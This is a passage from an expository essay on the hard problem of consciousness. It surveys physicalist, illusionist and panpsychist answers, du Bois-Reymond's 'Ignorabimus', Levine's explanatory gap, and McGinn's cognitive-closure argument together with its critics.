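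Fitch and colleagues think scientific progress will probably resolve the hard problem, as it resolved a similar puzzle about life. People once thought that living things needed a vital spirit, until biologists showed that life consists of many processes with physical explanations. Chalmers replies that believers in a vital spirit doubted whether physical mechanisms could do what living things do, such as reproduce, and that their doubts faded as biologists found the mechanisms. People who are puzzled by the feeling of hunger already accept that a brain can make someone eat. The vital spirit was also a hypothesis, which biologists could drop when they found a better one, but people know they feel hunger.

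This is a good reply to the claim that the two cases are alike, but it doesn't show that the bet will lose. Fitch and colleagues suggest that researchers may not yet know enough even to define consciousness properly, and that the concept may change as they learn more. In the meantime, they recommend asking, as Daniel Dennett did, what happens after something has become conscious. Experiments can address that question by comparing how people use signals they feel and signals they don't.

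Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, argue that the hard problem reduces to a problem about function. In their example, a drip and a hospital meal both supply nutrients, but only the meal, even a bad one, offers the experience of eating. They conclude that experience has value in itself, and that because people act to get what they value, experience has a function.

They also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which you are offered a large reward for becoming a zombie who carries on exactly as you do now. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they care about experience for its own sake. But a zombie twin given the same offer would also refuse, in the same words, so the refusal can't show that experience produces the behaviour. Even if it does, Chalmers would still ask why that behaviour needed a cause that feels like something.

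### Could there be an unfelt feeling?

Solms (2021), in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, argues that consciousness researchers chose the wrong example by concentrating on vision. People can see and learn without being aware of it, so an account of how vision works leaves open why seeing feels like anything. Solms thinks emotions and bodily drives are different, because a person can't have a feeling without feeling it.

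If "feeling" means a felt state, then by definition nothing can have feelings without felt states, just as no bachelor can be married. But this definition doesn't identify which mechanisms produce felt states. If "feeling" instead means registering a need and guiding choices, a zombie's brain could do that without any felt state.

Solms denies that he is only making a point about words. He notes that damage to two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem reliably causes loss of consciousness, and that electrical stimulation of this region can cause intense emotions, including sudden suicidal depression in people with no psychiatric illness. This is good evidence that human feelings depend on the brainstem, but it doesn't explain why activity there should feel like anything. As Chalmers points out, even a meter that detected experience directly would show only which mechanisms accompany it.

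Solms and colleagues try to close this gap with an argument about what a feeling is. They hold that a state like suffocation alarm is subjective, qualitative and selectively salient, and that a feeling just is a state with these features. They conclude that there must be something it is like to be a system with such states. They say they use these terms in their most deflationary sense, but in that sense the terms also apply to things that presumably feel nothing.

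| Term | What it means in the argument | An unfelt example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Good or bad for this particular system | A drought is bad for an oak |
| Qualitative | In a category of its own, so that it can't be added to the others | Height and weight in a medical record |
| Selectively salient | Given priority over other needs | The emergency call that a computer puts at the top of a queue |

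The argument about subjectivity also draws on the Markov blanket, the boundary that leaves an agent to infer the state of its body from limited signals. But such inference does not seem to be enough for subjectivity, since a phone also has to estimate its battery charge from limited signals.

None of these examples has all the features, and perhaps anything with all of them feels something. That would be an important discovery about which systems are conscious, but it wouldn't follow from the meanings of the words. The argument gets from "bad for the organism" to "feels bad" only by switching from the deflationary sense of "subjective" to the sense in which only conscious beings are subjects.

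The switch matters in practice because, on representational accounts, a state can have valence without being felt. An abstract in *Kinds of Consciousness Booklet* (2024) warns that behavioural signs of sentience may therefore reflect valenced states that are never conscious.

Solms and colleagues also argue that two people could swap their experiences of red and green with no effect on what they did, but that if they swapped pleasure and pain, they would surely make choices that soon killed them. In a footnote, they concede that this only limits how an emotion or drive can feel if it is conscious, and doesn't show that it has to be conscious. Pain-pleasure inverts, who would enjoy injuries and still run away from them, cast doubt even on those limits.

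According to Solms and colleagues, Thomas Nagel accepts that an "affective zombie", a creature with working emotions and drives but no feelings, is logically impossible. They also quote a 2023 lecture in which Nagel said that basic feelings such as pain, hunger and thirst were the most promising place to look for a unified account of mind and body. Nagel therefore agrees with them about where to look, but even if he is right that affective zombies are impossible, someone still has to explain why.

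Solms's own explanation is that physiology and feeling are two aspects of one process. He compares them with lightning and thunder, which both come from an electrical discharge. But while a physicist can work out that a discharge will heat the air fast enough to send out the pressure wave we hear as thunder, nobody can yet work out from the equations of homeostasis that running short of energy will feel like hunger.

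### Three physicalist answers

Physicalists who want to dissolve the question have three main options, which differ over whether a hungry zombie makes sense and whether one could exist.

| View | Can we coherently imagine a hungry zombie? | Could one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic functionalism | No | No |
| A posteriori identity | Yes | No |
| Illusionism | Yes, if it lacks only the special qualities that feelings seem to have | Yes, because people lack those qualities too |

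**Analytic functionalism**, which the philosophers David Lewis and David Armstrong developed in the 1960s, holds that words like "hunger" and "pain" are defined by the typical causes and effects of the states they name. Pain is the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes a creature try to escape, so it is contradictory to say that a zombie has this state but isn't in pain. Feeling bad consists in having that kind of effect on the creature. Selection explains why animals have states with those effects, so on this view it also completely explains why pain feels bad.

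The main problem with this view is that it doesn't seem to match what people mean by "pain". In 1980 Lewis himself described an imaginary madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Such a person seems possible, although his pain has none of the usual causes or effects. Lewis answered that the madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays pain's usual role in other people. This answer allows for the madman, but it means that whether something hurts him depends partly on what goes on in everyone else. It also rules out a whole species of inverts by definition, though many people think they can imagine one.

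**A posteriori identity** is the view that pain is a brain state, and that scientists can discover this only by investigation, as they discovered that water is H₂O. If pain is a brain state, zombies are impossible, but we can still imagine them because reasoning alone can't reveal the identity.

Saul Kripke raised an objection in the 1970s. When people think they are imagining water that isn't H₂O, they are really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. No one can explain away an imagined pain in the same way, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

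The usual answer is the phenomenal concept strategy, which philosophers such as Brian Loar and David Papineau have defended. They argue that people have two concepts of the same brain state. A neuroscientist can describe it from the outside, while someone who has had toothache can pick it out by recalling or recognizing the experience. Reasoning alone can't take someone from one concept to the other, so on this view pain and the brain state seem distinct even though they are the same thing.

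If pain's unpleasantness is a brain state, it has whatever effects that state has, and selection can favour it like any other useful state. The view's main weakness is that it offers no explanation of why this brain state is unpleasant rather than pleasant, beyond the statement that it is. Chalmers objects that if we can't derive the link between brain and feeling from physics, a theory has to treat it as basic, just as a dualist's theory does.

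In 2007 he added a dilemma about the special concepts. If we can imagine a zombie without them, then physical facts don't explain why we have them. If a zombie would have them too, then the concepts can't explain how we know about our experiences, since a zombie has no experiences to know about. Supporters can reply that the difference between the two ways of thinking would make the concepts seem inexplicable even if they weren't. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubts the identity.

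**Illusionism** is the view that feelings only seem to have private, inexplicable qualities. Keith Frankish named it in 2016, but Dennett had long defended something similar. Dennett compared consciousness to the display on a computer screen, where folders help people use the machine even though there are no folders inside it. On this view, the brain represents its own activity in a simplified form, which makes people think their pains have a special inner quality.

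Illusionists accept that people are in pain. They think a burn puts someone in a state that grips their attention, makes them desperate for relief, and seems awful to them, but they deny that it has any further quality of awfulness to explain. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry treat illusionism as a form of epiphenomenalism, but the two are different. The way the brain represents an injury can have many effects, so selection can favour animals whose brains represent injuries as terrible.

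According to the summary by Fitch and colleagues, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that sensations developed from reflexes. In his account, animals stopped making some of the movements but kept the brain's copies of the commands, which became a private record of how they were responding to a stimulus. Humphrey believes that only birds and mammals took the final steps to phenomenal consciousness. He once called the result an illusion but later preferred the word "surrealism". He thinks sensations appear in this strange form because it makes experiences matter to the animal. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, he accepts that his account is at best partly right, but hopes it proves that a materialist explanation is possible.

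Illusionism is very hard to believe. A straight stick can seem bent in water, but if a tooth seems to hurt, it surely does hurt. A letter in The New York Review of Books quotes Nagel's summary of Dennett's view, that experience "is just a belief, manifested in what I am inclined to say", and estimates that 99.9% of humanity would disagree. Chalmers says that such a theory avoids the question, because experience is what a theory of consciousness has to explain.

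Illusionists can use Chalmers's zombie argument against him. His zombie twin would also insist that its toothache had an indescribable inner quality, and would write the same books about the hard problem. It would do so for purely physical reasons. If physical events have only physical causes, the same reasons explain why Chalmers says these things, so his saying them is poor evidence that the quality exists. This is a serious difficulty for any dualist who accepts that premise. It has less force against someone who answers that their evidence is the toothache itself, not what they say about it.

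### Could experience have been there from the start?

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup reaches the opposite conclusion to the illusionists. In *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he argues that if materialism were true, natural selection could never have produced experience. Since we obviously have experiences, he concludes that they must have been a basic part of nature from the beginning.

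1. Materialism describes everything in terms of quantities, such as mass, charge and spin.
2. It holds that these quantities produce all physical effects.
3. Experiences consist of qualities, which quantities don't capture. Telling Helen Keller, who was blind, that red light has a frequency of about 430 trillion cycles per second would not have told her what it is like to see red.
4. So if materialism is true, experience has no effects.
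5. Selection favours only what has effects on survival and reproduction, so it could not have favoured experience.

The last step doesn't rule out evolution, because traits can evolve without being selected for. Experience could be a by-product, like the weight of a polar bear's coat. Kastrup's conclusion also requires the claim that evolution couldn't have produced experience as a by-product.

Physicalists will object earlier, at the fourth step. The Helen Keller example shows that a person can know a number without knowing what an experience is like, but it doesn't show that the number and the experience belong to different things. If an experience of red is a brain state, a scientist can measure that state and it can have effects, even though a blind person could not learn from the measurements what red looks like.

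Kastrup's conclusion would also leave much of the original question unanswered. Even if experience has always existed, there was no hunger until there were animals that could run short of food, and we would still want to know why running short of food feels unpleasant.

Chalmers, too, thinks that experience may be a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, but he gives evolution a larger role. In his view, basic laws determine which physical systems are conscious, and natural selection explains why some of those systems exist. Similarly, eyes evolved, but the laws of optics they depend on did not. If he is right, evolution can explain why some animals have the kind of brain that feels hunger, but not why that kind of brain feels it.

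## Why some think the mind-body relation cannot be explained

Another science might explain why a certain kind of brain feels hunger, even if the history of life can't. Some thinkers doubt this, but their claims differ.

1. Nobody can explain at present how brain activity gives rise to feeling.
2. Human beings will never be able to explain it.
3. There is no explanation to find.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. If no explanation exists, humans will never have one, but an explanation could exist and still be beyond them. Past failure is direct evidence only that we have no explanation now.

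### A complete map of the atoms

In his lecture *Ignoramos et ignorabimus* (1872), given to a congress of scientists and doctors in Leipzig, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond asked what we would still not understand if we knew everything about the movements of matter. The lecture appears in his collected speeches (1912) as *Über die Grenzen des Naturerkennens*, "On the Limits of Our Knowledge of Nature".

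An astronomer who knows where the planets are and how they move can calculate their past and future positions. Du Bois-Reymond imagined a scientist with the same kind of knowledge of every atom in a gland or a muscle. This scientist would understand secretion and contraction completely, and the only remaining question would be what matter and force are in themselves.

With the same knowledge of a brain, the scientist could say which atoms move in which way when someone enjoys music or has an agonising pain in the face. But the scientist would find only matter in motion, and du Bois-Reymond thought that no movement of particles could explain why someone feels anything. He thought the difficulty began with the first simple creature that felt pleasure or pain, so it doesn't depend on human intelligence or language.

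Du Bois-Reymond didn't doubt that minds depend on brains. He expected that an atom-by-atom copy of Julius Caesar at the Rubicon would have Caesar's memories and ambitions. But he thought that even a mind clever enough to build the copy wouldn't understand why it had them. The zoologist Carl Vogt had said that thought is to the brain as bile is to the liver or urine to the kidneys. Du Bois-Reymond's only complaint was that this comparison implies we could explain how the brain produces thought, as we can explain how the kidneys produce urine.

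He ended with the word "Ignorabimus", Latin for "we will not know". He clearly thought that no explanation in terms of moving matter exists, since his imagined scientist would fail to find one too. But he allowed that anyone who understood what matter and force really are might also understand how matter can feel, and he even called this the simplest hypothesis. He therefore left open whether there is an explanation, but believed that humans would never have it.

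The weak point in Emil du Bois-Reymond's argument is his confidence about the future. In 1872 he called it "absolutely and forever inconceivable" that atoms of carbon and hydrogen should care how they are arranged. But he could only judge what was conceivable to him then, and physicists have since accepted many things he would have found inconceivable.

### Why the firing of C-fibres hurts

Joseph Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, gave the problem the name "explanatory gap". He compared two statements:

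- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are slow, uninsulated nerve fibres that carry the dull pain following the first, sharp pain of a burn. Philosophers use "C-fibre firing" as a stand-in for whatever physical state pain turns out to be.

Physics explains how moving molecules make mercury expand in a thermometer and make warm gases rise. Once we understand how molecules do everything that heat does, nothing about heat remains to be explained. Identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres similarly explains what pain does. A sharp piece of metal excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off avoidance. But Levine argued that this doesn't explain how pain feels. Nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to fit the feel of pain better than some quite different feel.

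Kripke argued that pain is not the firing of C-fibres, because it seems possible to have pain without that firing. Levine thought this apparent possibility supports only a claim about explanation. As long as we don't understand how the two are connected, we can imagine either without the other, whether or not they are the same thing.

He considered the reply that some facts have no explanation. Physicists don't derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, for example, and this bothers few people. He answered that gravity acts on all matter, whereas consciousness seems to occur only in highly organized systems such as brains. Materialists expect the simpler parts of such a system to explain what it does, so it would be odd if a fact with no explanation first appeared at that level of organization.

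The gap also makes it hard to tell whether creatures unlike us feel pain. Aliens might behave as if they were in pain but have hydraulic nervous systems, in which "D-valves" open where our C-fibres fire. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the aliens feel none, but if it is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, they may be in agony. Both hypotheses fit everything we know about people. An explanation of why C-fibres hurt would settle the question, because it would identify the features a nervous system needs to produce pain. Hermit crabs pose the same problem, since their nervous systems are very unlike ours and nobody knows how similar to ours a nervous system must be for an animal to feel pain.

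Papineau (2011) thinks the gap is an illusion that comes entirely from a stubborn intuition that mind and brain are two things. In his view, someone who fully believed that pain was a brain state would see nothing left to explain. This may be right, but it requires an account of why we have such an intuition about pain and not about heat. Levine's account is that we have explained heat but not pain.

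In 1983 Levine claimed only that materialist theories do not explain why pain feels the way it does. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since moved towards the view that a subject's relation to its experience is primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains it.

### Leaving the point of view behind

Nagel had already suggested why the usual methods of science might fail here. Scientists understand things better by relying less on how they appear to human beings. A Martian who couldn't see could still learn that lightning is an electrical discharge. The way lightning looks is an effect it has on people, so a theory of lightning can leave out its appearance.

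A theory of hunger can't leave out how hunger feels, because the feeling is what the theory is meant to explain. Nagel argued that a less personal description of an experience would take us further from its real nature.

He thought it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He compared our position with that of an early Greek philosopher who hears that matter is energy. The statement is true, but the philosopher has no idea how it could be. People can also have evidence for something they don't understand. If someone who has never heard of metamorphosis seals a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later, they have reason to believe that one became the other.

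Nagel therefore belongs with those who say that we have no explanation now. He hoped for an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing the structure of experiences to creatures that can't have them, such as sight to someone born blind. He later suggested that nature has purposes, which was another attempt at progress. He did think that some facts may always be beyond human concepts, including exactly how hunger feels to a bat, but that is a separate question from why the bat's brain produces any hunger at all.

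### McGinn's argument for cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the mind-body relation has an explanation but humans can't understand it. He called this limit cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't grasp the property of being an electron, even though electrons exist.

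His argument has five steps.

1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. McGinn calls it P.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal P.
3. Perception of the brain doesn't reveal P.
4. Inference from what we perceive in the brain won't introduce P either.
5. Introspection and the study of the brain are the only routes to P, so humans are closed to it.

McGinn supports the first step by ruling out the alternatives. Brains cause consciousness, and he thinks they must do so through a natural property, by a miracle, or as a brute fact with no explanation. He rejects miracles and finds brute facts implausible. He says we believe that living things arose from lifeless matter by some natural process, and would still believe it if we couldn't discover the process.

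The second step is the least controversial. Someone with toothache is directly aware of the pain, but however closely they attend to it, they won't detect how it depends on neurons. Nor will they find out by analysing the concept of pain.

For the third step, McGinn points out that a surgeon can see the shape and colour of a brain but not what the patient is feeling. He asks readers to imagine any visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. He thinks this is because the senses present things as laid out in space, while consciousness doesn't seem to be built from smaller processes in space. Liquidity is different because a liquid and its molecules are both in space, and we can understand how the molecules make up the liquid.

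Scientists often discover properties that nobody can perceive, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step. McGinn thinks new theoretical concepts resemble what we have observed. We get the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining a visible object made much smaller. Doing this with parts of the brain gives us only the idea of smaller parts. He adds that inference without this limit would also fail, because scientists introduce only the properties they need to explain their data. They can explain why neurons fire without mentioning consciousness, so he argues that they will never need the property that explains it.

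### A natural link that humans can't grasp

McGinn holds that the link between brain and consciousness is not strange in itself. The science describing it would be no more remarkable than our account of how the liver makes bile. He suspects that P, the property that explains the link, is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language, which we understand better. He thinks the link seems miraculous because of our own cognitive limits, and that realizing this removes the philosophical problem, though the scientific one remains.

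He leaves open whether any mind could solve it. Larger brains wouldn't help our descendants if they still formed concepts as we do. A mind that thought about brains as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the answer easy.

If McGinn is right, several questions about imaginary creatures also have answers that we can't know. We could never know whether two people with the same brain states could see colours differently. Presumably we also couldn't know whether inverts, which enjoy injury but flee from it, are possible, even if P rules them out.

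Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, objects that McGinn's argument undermines its own first step, that some natural property P explains consciousness. McGinn claims that no spatial property could explain consciousness, so P must be non-spatial. But Descartes's theory counts as supernatural because it explains the mind by something non-spatial. If P is non-spatial too, it is hard to see why it should count as natural.

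The objection depends on what "spatial" means. If it means having a shape or size, then electric charge is natural but not spatial. Science already deals with non-spatial properties in that sense, so the third step gives little reason to think P is out of reach. If it means belonging to something located in space, then P is spatial, because it belongs to the brain. McGinn needs a meaning on which P is natural but isn't the kind of property science can introduce, and his paper doesn't clearly supply one.

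### Minds shaped for survival

McGinn's argument starts from the idea that minds, like bodies, are biological products with strengths and weaknesses. He took this idea partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1975 distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has solved them yet, from mysteries, which they aren't equipped to solve. A rat, for instance, can learn many mazes but not one in which it must turn at every prime number.

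Chomsky thought that some questions are mysteries, permanently beyond human understanding, and suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be one. McGinn argued that the mind-body relation is another. Both thought that the abilities that make us good at some subjects may make us bad at others. For example, McGinn thought that a mind suited to understanding matter in motion may be unsuited to understanding itself.

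Natural selection seems to strengthen the case that the mind-body relation cannot be explained. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) summarize the reasoning, which they oppose, that human brains evolved to deal with practical problems in their surroundings, not to uncover the basic nature of the universe. Darwin expressed a similar worry in 1881, when he wrote of his "horrid doubt" about whether to trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals.

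This makes it likely that human understanding has limits, but it doesn't show where they are. Natural selection didn't prepare our ancestors for calculus or relativity any more than for the mind-body problem, but people developed both. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke seems to have been wrong.

People also extend their abilities in ways that other animals don't. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, in *The end of science?*, consider the mysterian position much less modest than it looks, and they distinguish what a bare brain can do from what it can do with support. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper. Pavlov, in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, reviews the idea that a scientific team might have access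 to a solution. McGinn can reply that writing things down and working with colleagues help only with ideas that somebody can form, so the dispute again depends on his claim about inference.

### Testing the claim about inference

The history of science doesn't fit well with the idea that new concepts must resemble what we perceive. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell first pictured the electromagnetic field as a mass of spinning cells, then stated its laws without the picture. In 1925 two physicists proposed that electrons spin, to explain details of the light atoms give off. The surface of a spinning ball of the right size would move faster than light, so physicists stopped picturing the electron as a spinning ball but kept spin as one of its properties. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects more generally that the closure thesis rests on a naive empiricism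 and doesn't fit intellectual history.

These cases don't refute McGinn's broader claim. Scientists introduced both properties to explain physical data, and he can say that physical data will only lead to more physics.

But researchers can use more than physical data. Owen Flanagan, who named the "mysterians" according to Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*, rejected their pessimism. He recommended studying consciousness by combining people's reports of their experiences with psychology and neuroscience. Derek Denton's team did something like this when they compared men's ratings of their thirst with activity in the cingulate cortex. McGinn argues that neither introspection alone nor the study of the brain alone will reveal P, but this doesn't show that combining them would fail too.

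Colour vision provides a precedent. In 1802 Thomas Young proposed that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, long before anyone could measure them. The best evidence came from experience, since people can match almost any colour by mixing three lights. Biologists confirmed the three receptors in the 1960s.

| What scientists inferred | What it explained | Is it like something we can see, only smaller? | Did the data include experiences? |
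|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Pressure and heat of gases | Yes | No |
| Electromagnetic field | Electric and magnetic forces, and light | No | No |
| Electron spin | Details of the light from atoms | No | No |
| Three colour receptors | Which mixtures of light look the same | Yes | Yes |

The first three cases show that inference can go well beyond what we perceive, and the last shows that it can start from experience. A theory of consciousness would probably have to do both at once, which none of these four cases did. Young's theory of receptors explains why two mixtures of light look the same, but not why we have any experience when we see them. McGinn's fourth step is therefore unproven, though nobody has produced a counterexample.

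In his 1991 review of McGinn, Daniel Dennett complained that someone who sets limits to human thought should at least look at the new concepts scientists have made available. McGinn had already answered that discoveries about the brain seem to take us further from consciousness. For instance, discovering the thirst neurons' sensor did not help explain why thirst feels unpleasant. But the failure of existing concepts doesn't show that every future concept will fail.

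### Can people understand a question they can't answer?

Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that nobody can fully understand a problem without some idea of what would solve it. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, illustrates this with the question of how much John weighs. Anyone who understands the question knows that "150 pounds" would answer it, even if wrongly, and that "yes" would not. Rats can't grasp trigonometry, but they aren't puzzled by it either. Since people are puzzled by consciousness, Kriegel concludes that they must be able to grasp the answer.

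McGinn's paper contains a possible reply. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only of things it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that heating a sealed gas raises the pressure and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. Victorian physicists were in a similar position for a time. They knew that whatever kept the sun hot had to be a very large source of energy, but they could not say what it was, because nobody had the concept of nuclear fusion until decades later.

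Kriegel could say that the Victorians could at least have learned about fusion. But his argument must then assume that anyone who can describe what an answer must do can also learn the answer, which McGinn denies. In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a reply to Kriegel, Demircioğlu also finds the argument unconvincing.

### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People can understand part of the world by having an accurate theory of it, and they can understand a theory by finding it intuitive. Each can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, is intuitive but false. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a combination of two places at once, which hardly anyone can picture, yet physicists use its equations to make accurate predictions.

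Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only intuition. He reports that the head spins, that the link between mind and brain seems eerie and that no property of the brain we can imagine would satisfy us. Even if all of this is true, scientists could still find the correct theory. Vlerick and Boudry add that if our intuitions evolved to help our ancestors survive, as McGinn accepts, a feeling of deep mystery is poor evidence about what science can discover.

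This objection is strong against McGinn's third step, which asks readers to consult their sense of mystery, but weaker against the fourth, which is about how we form concepts. McGinn says that if God gave us P, we would stop being baffled, so he doesn't think the trouble is just that the truth would feel strange.

The comparison with quantum mechanics also doesn't close Levine's explanatory gap. A complete list of which brain states go with which feelings would let scientists predict every pain, but it wouldn't explain why any of those states hurts. Vlerick and Boudry could answer that the true theory might be more than a list. They accept that they haven't shown that humans can find such a theory, and claim only that McGinn hasn't ruled out the possibility.

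### Explaining a pain without causing one

The philosopher Patricia Churchland accused McGinn in 2014 of a "whopping flaw". She argued that nobody should expect the explanation of a thing to produce that thing, since a complete account of pregnancy doesn't make its readers pregnant. The newsletter Figs in Winter makes a similar point about cycling. A textbook can fully explain how people balance on a bicycle, even though the reader may still fall off.

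The reply works against anyone who rejects neuroscience on the grounds that reading about pain doesn't hurt. McGinn comes closest to that mistake in an argument about bats. To understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, he says, we would need the concept of that experience, and we can't have the concept without the experience. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* defends him against Churchland and an earlier objection by Robert Kirk. On this reading, McGinn requires only that people grasp a theory's concepts before they can understand it, not that the theory give them the experience.

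He doesn't apply the bat argument to human beings, who already know what their own pain is like. Someone with a toothache and a neuroscience textbook has both the experience and the theory, but can still wonder why the activity described in the book hurts.

### If there is no explanation

McGinn's first step could also be wrong because nothing explains the link between mind and body. Closer to Truth's *The Bat and the Ghost* interprets Descartes as holding that the union of mind and body is basic, meaning that nothing else explains it. Chalmers's view is close to this, because nothing would explain his basic laws linking physical systems with experience.

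McGinn finds it implausible that the connection between mind and body is a brute fact, but every theory has to leave something unexplained. Levine raises a more serious worry, that a connection involving something as complex as a brain shouldn't be a basic fact. Chalmers's laws would avoid this problem if they also applied to very simple systems. But the fit between feelings and behaviour would still look like a coincidence unless the laws themselves made it more likely.

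McGinn had not changed his mind by July 2026, when a reader of his website asked what philosophical problems could be, if not a mismatch between human minds and the world. He replied in *Letter from Robert K* (2026) that mysterianism is "the least implausible explanation".

The question may instead rest on a mistake. Vlerick and Boudry compare it with asking how an immortal soul enters and leaves the body. If there are no such souls, nobody will ever answer that question, and the failure would not be evidence of any limit to the human mind. Illusionists think the puzzle about pain rests on a similar mistake, though it is much harder to doubt that a burn hurts than to doubt that people have souls.
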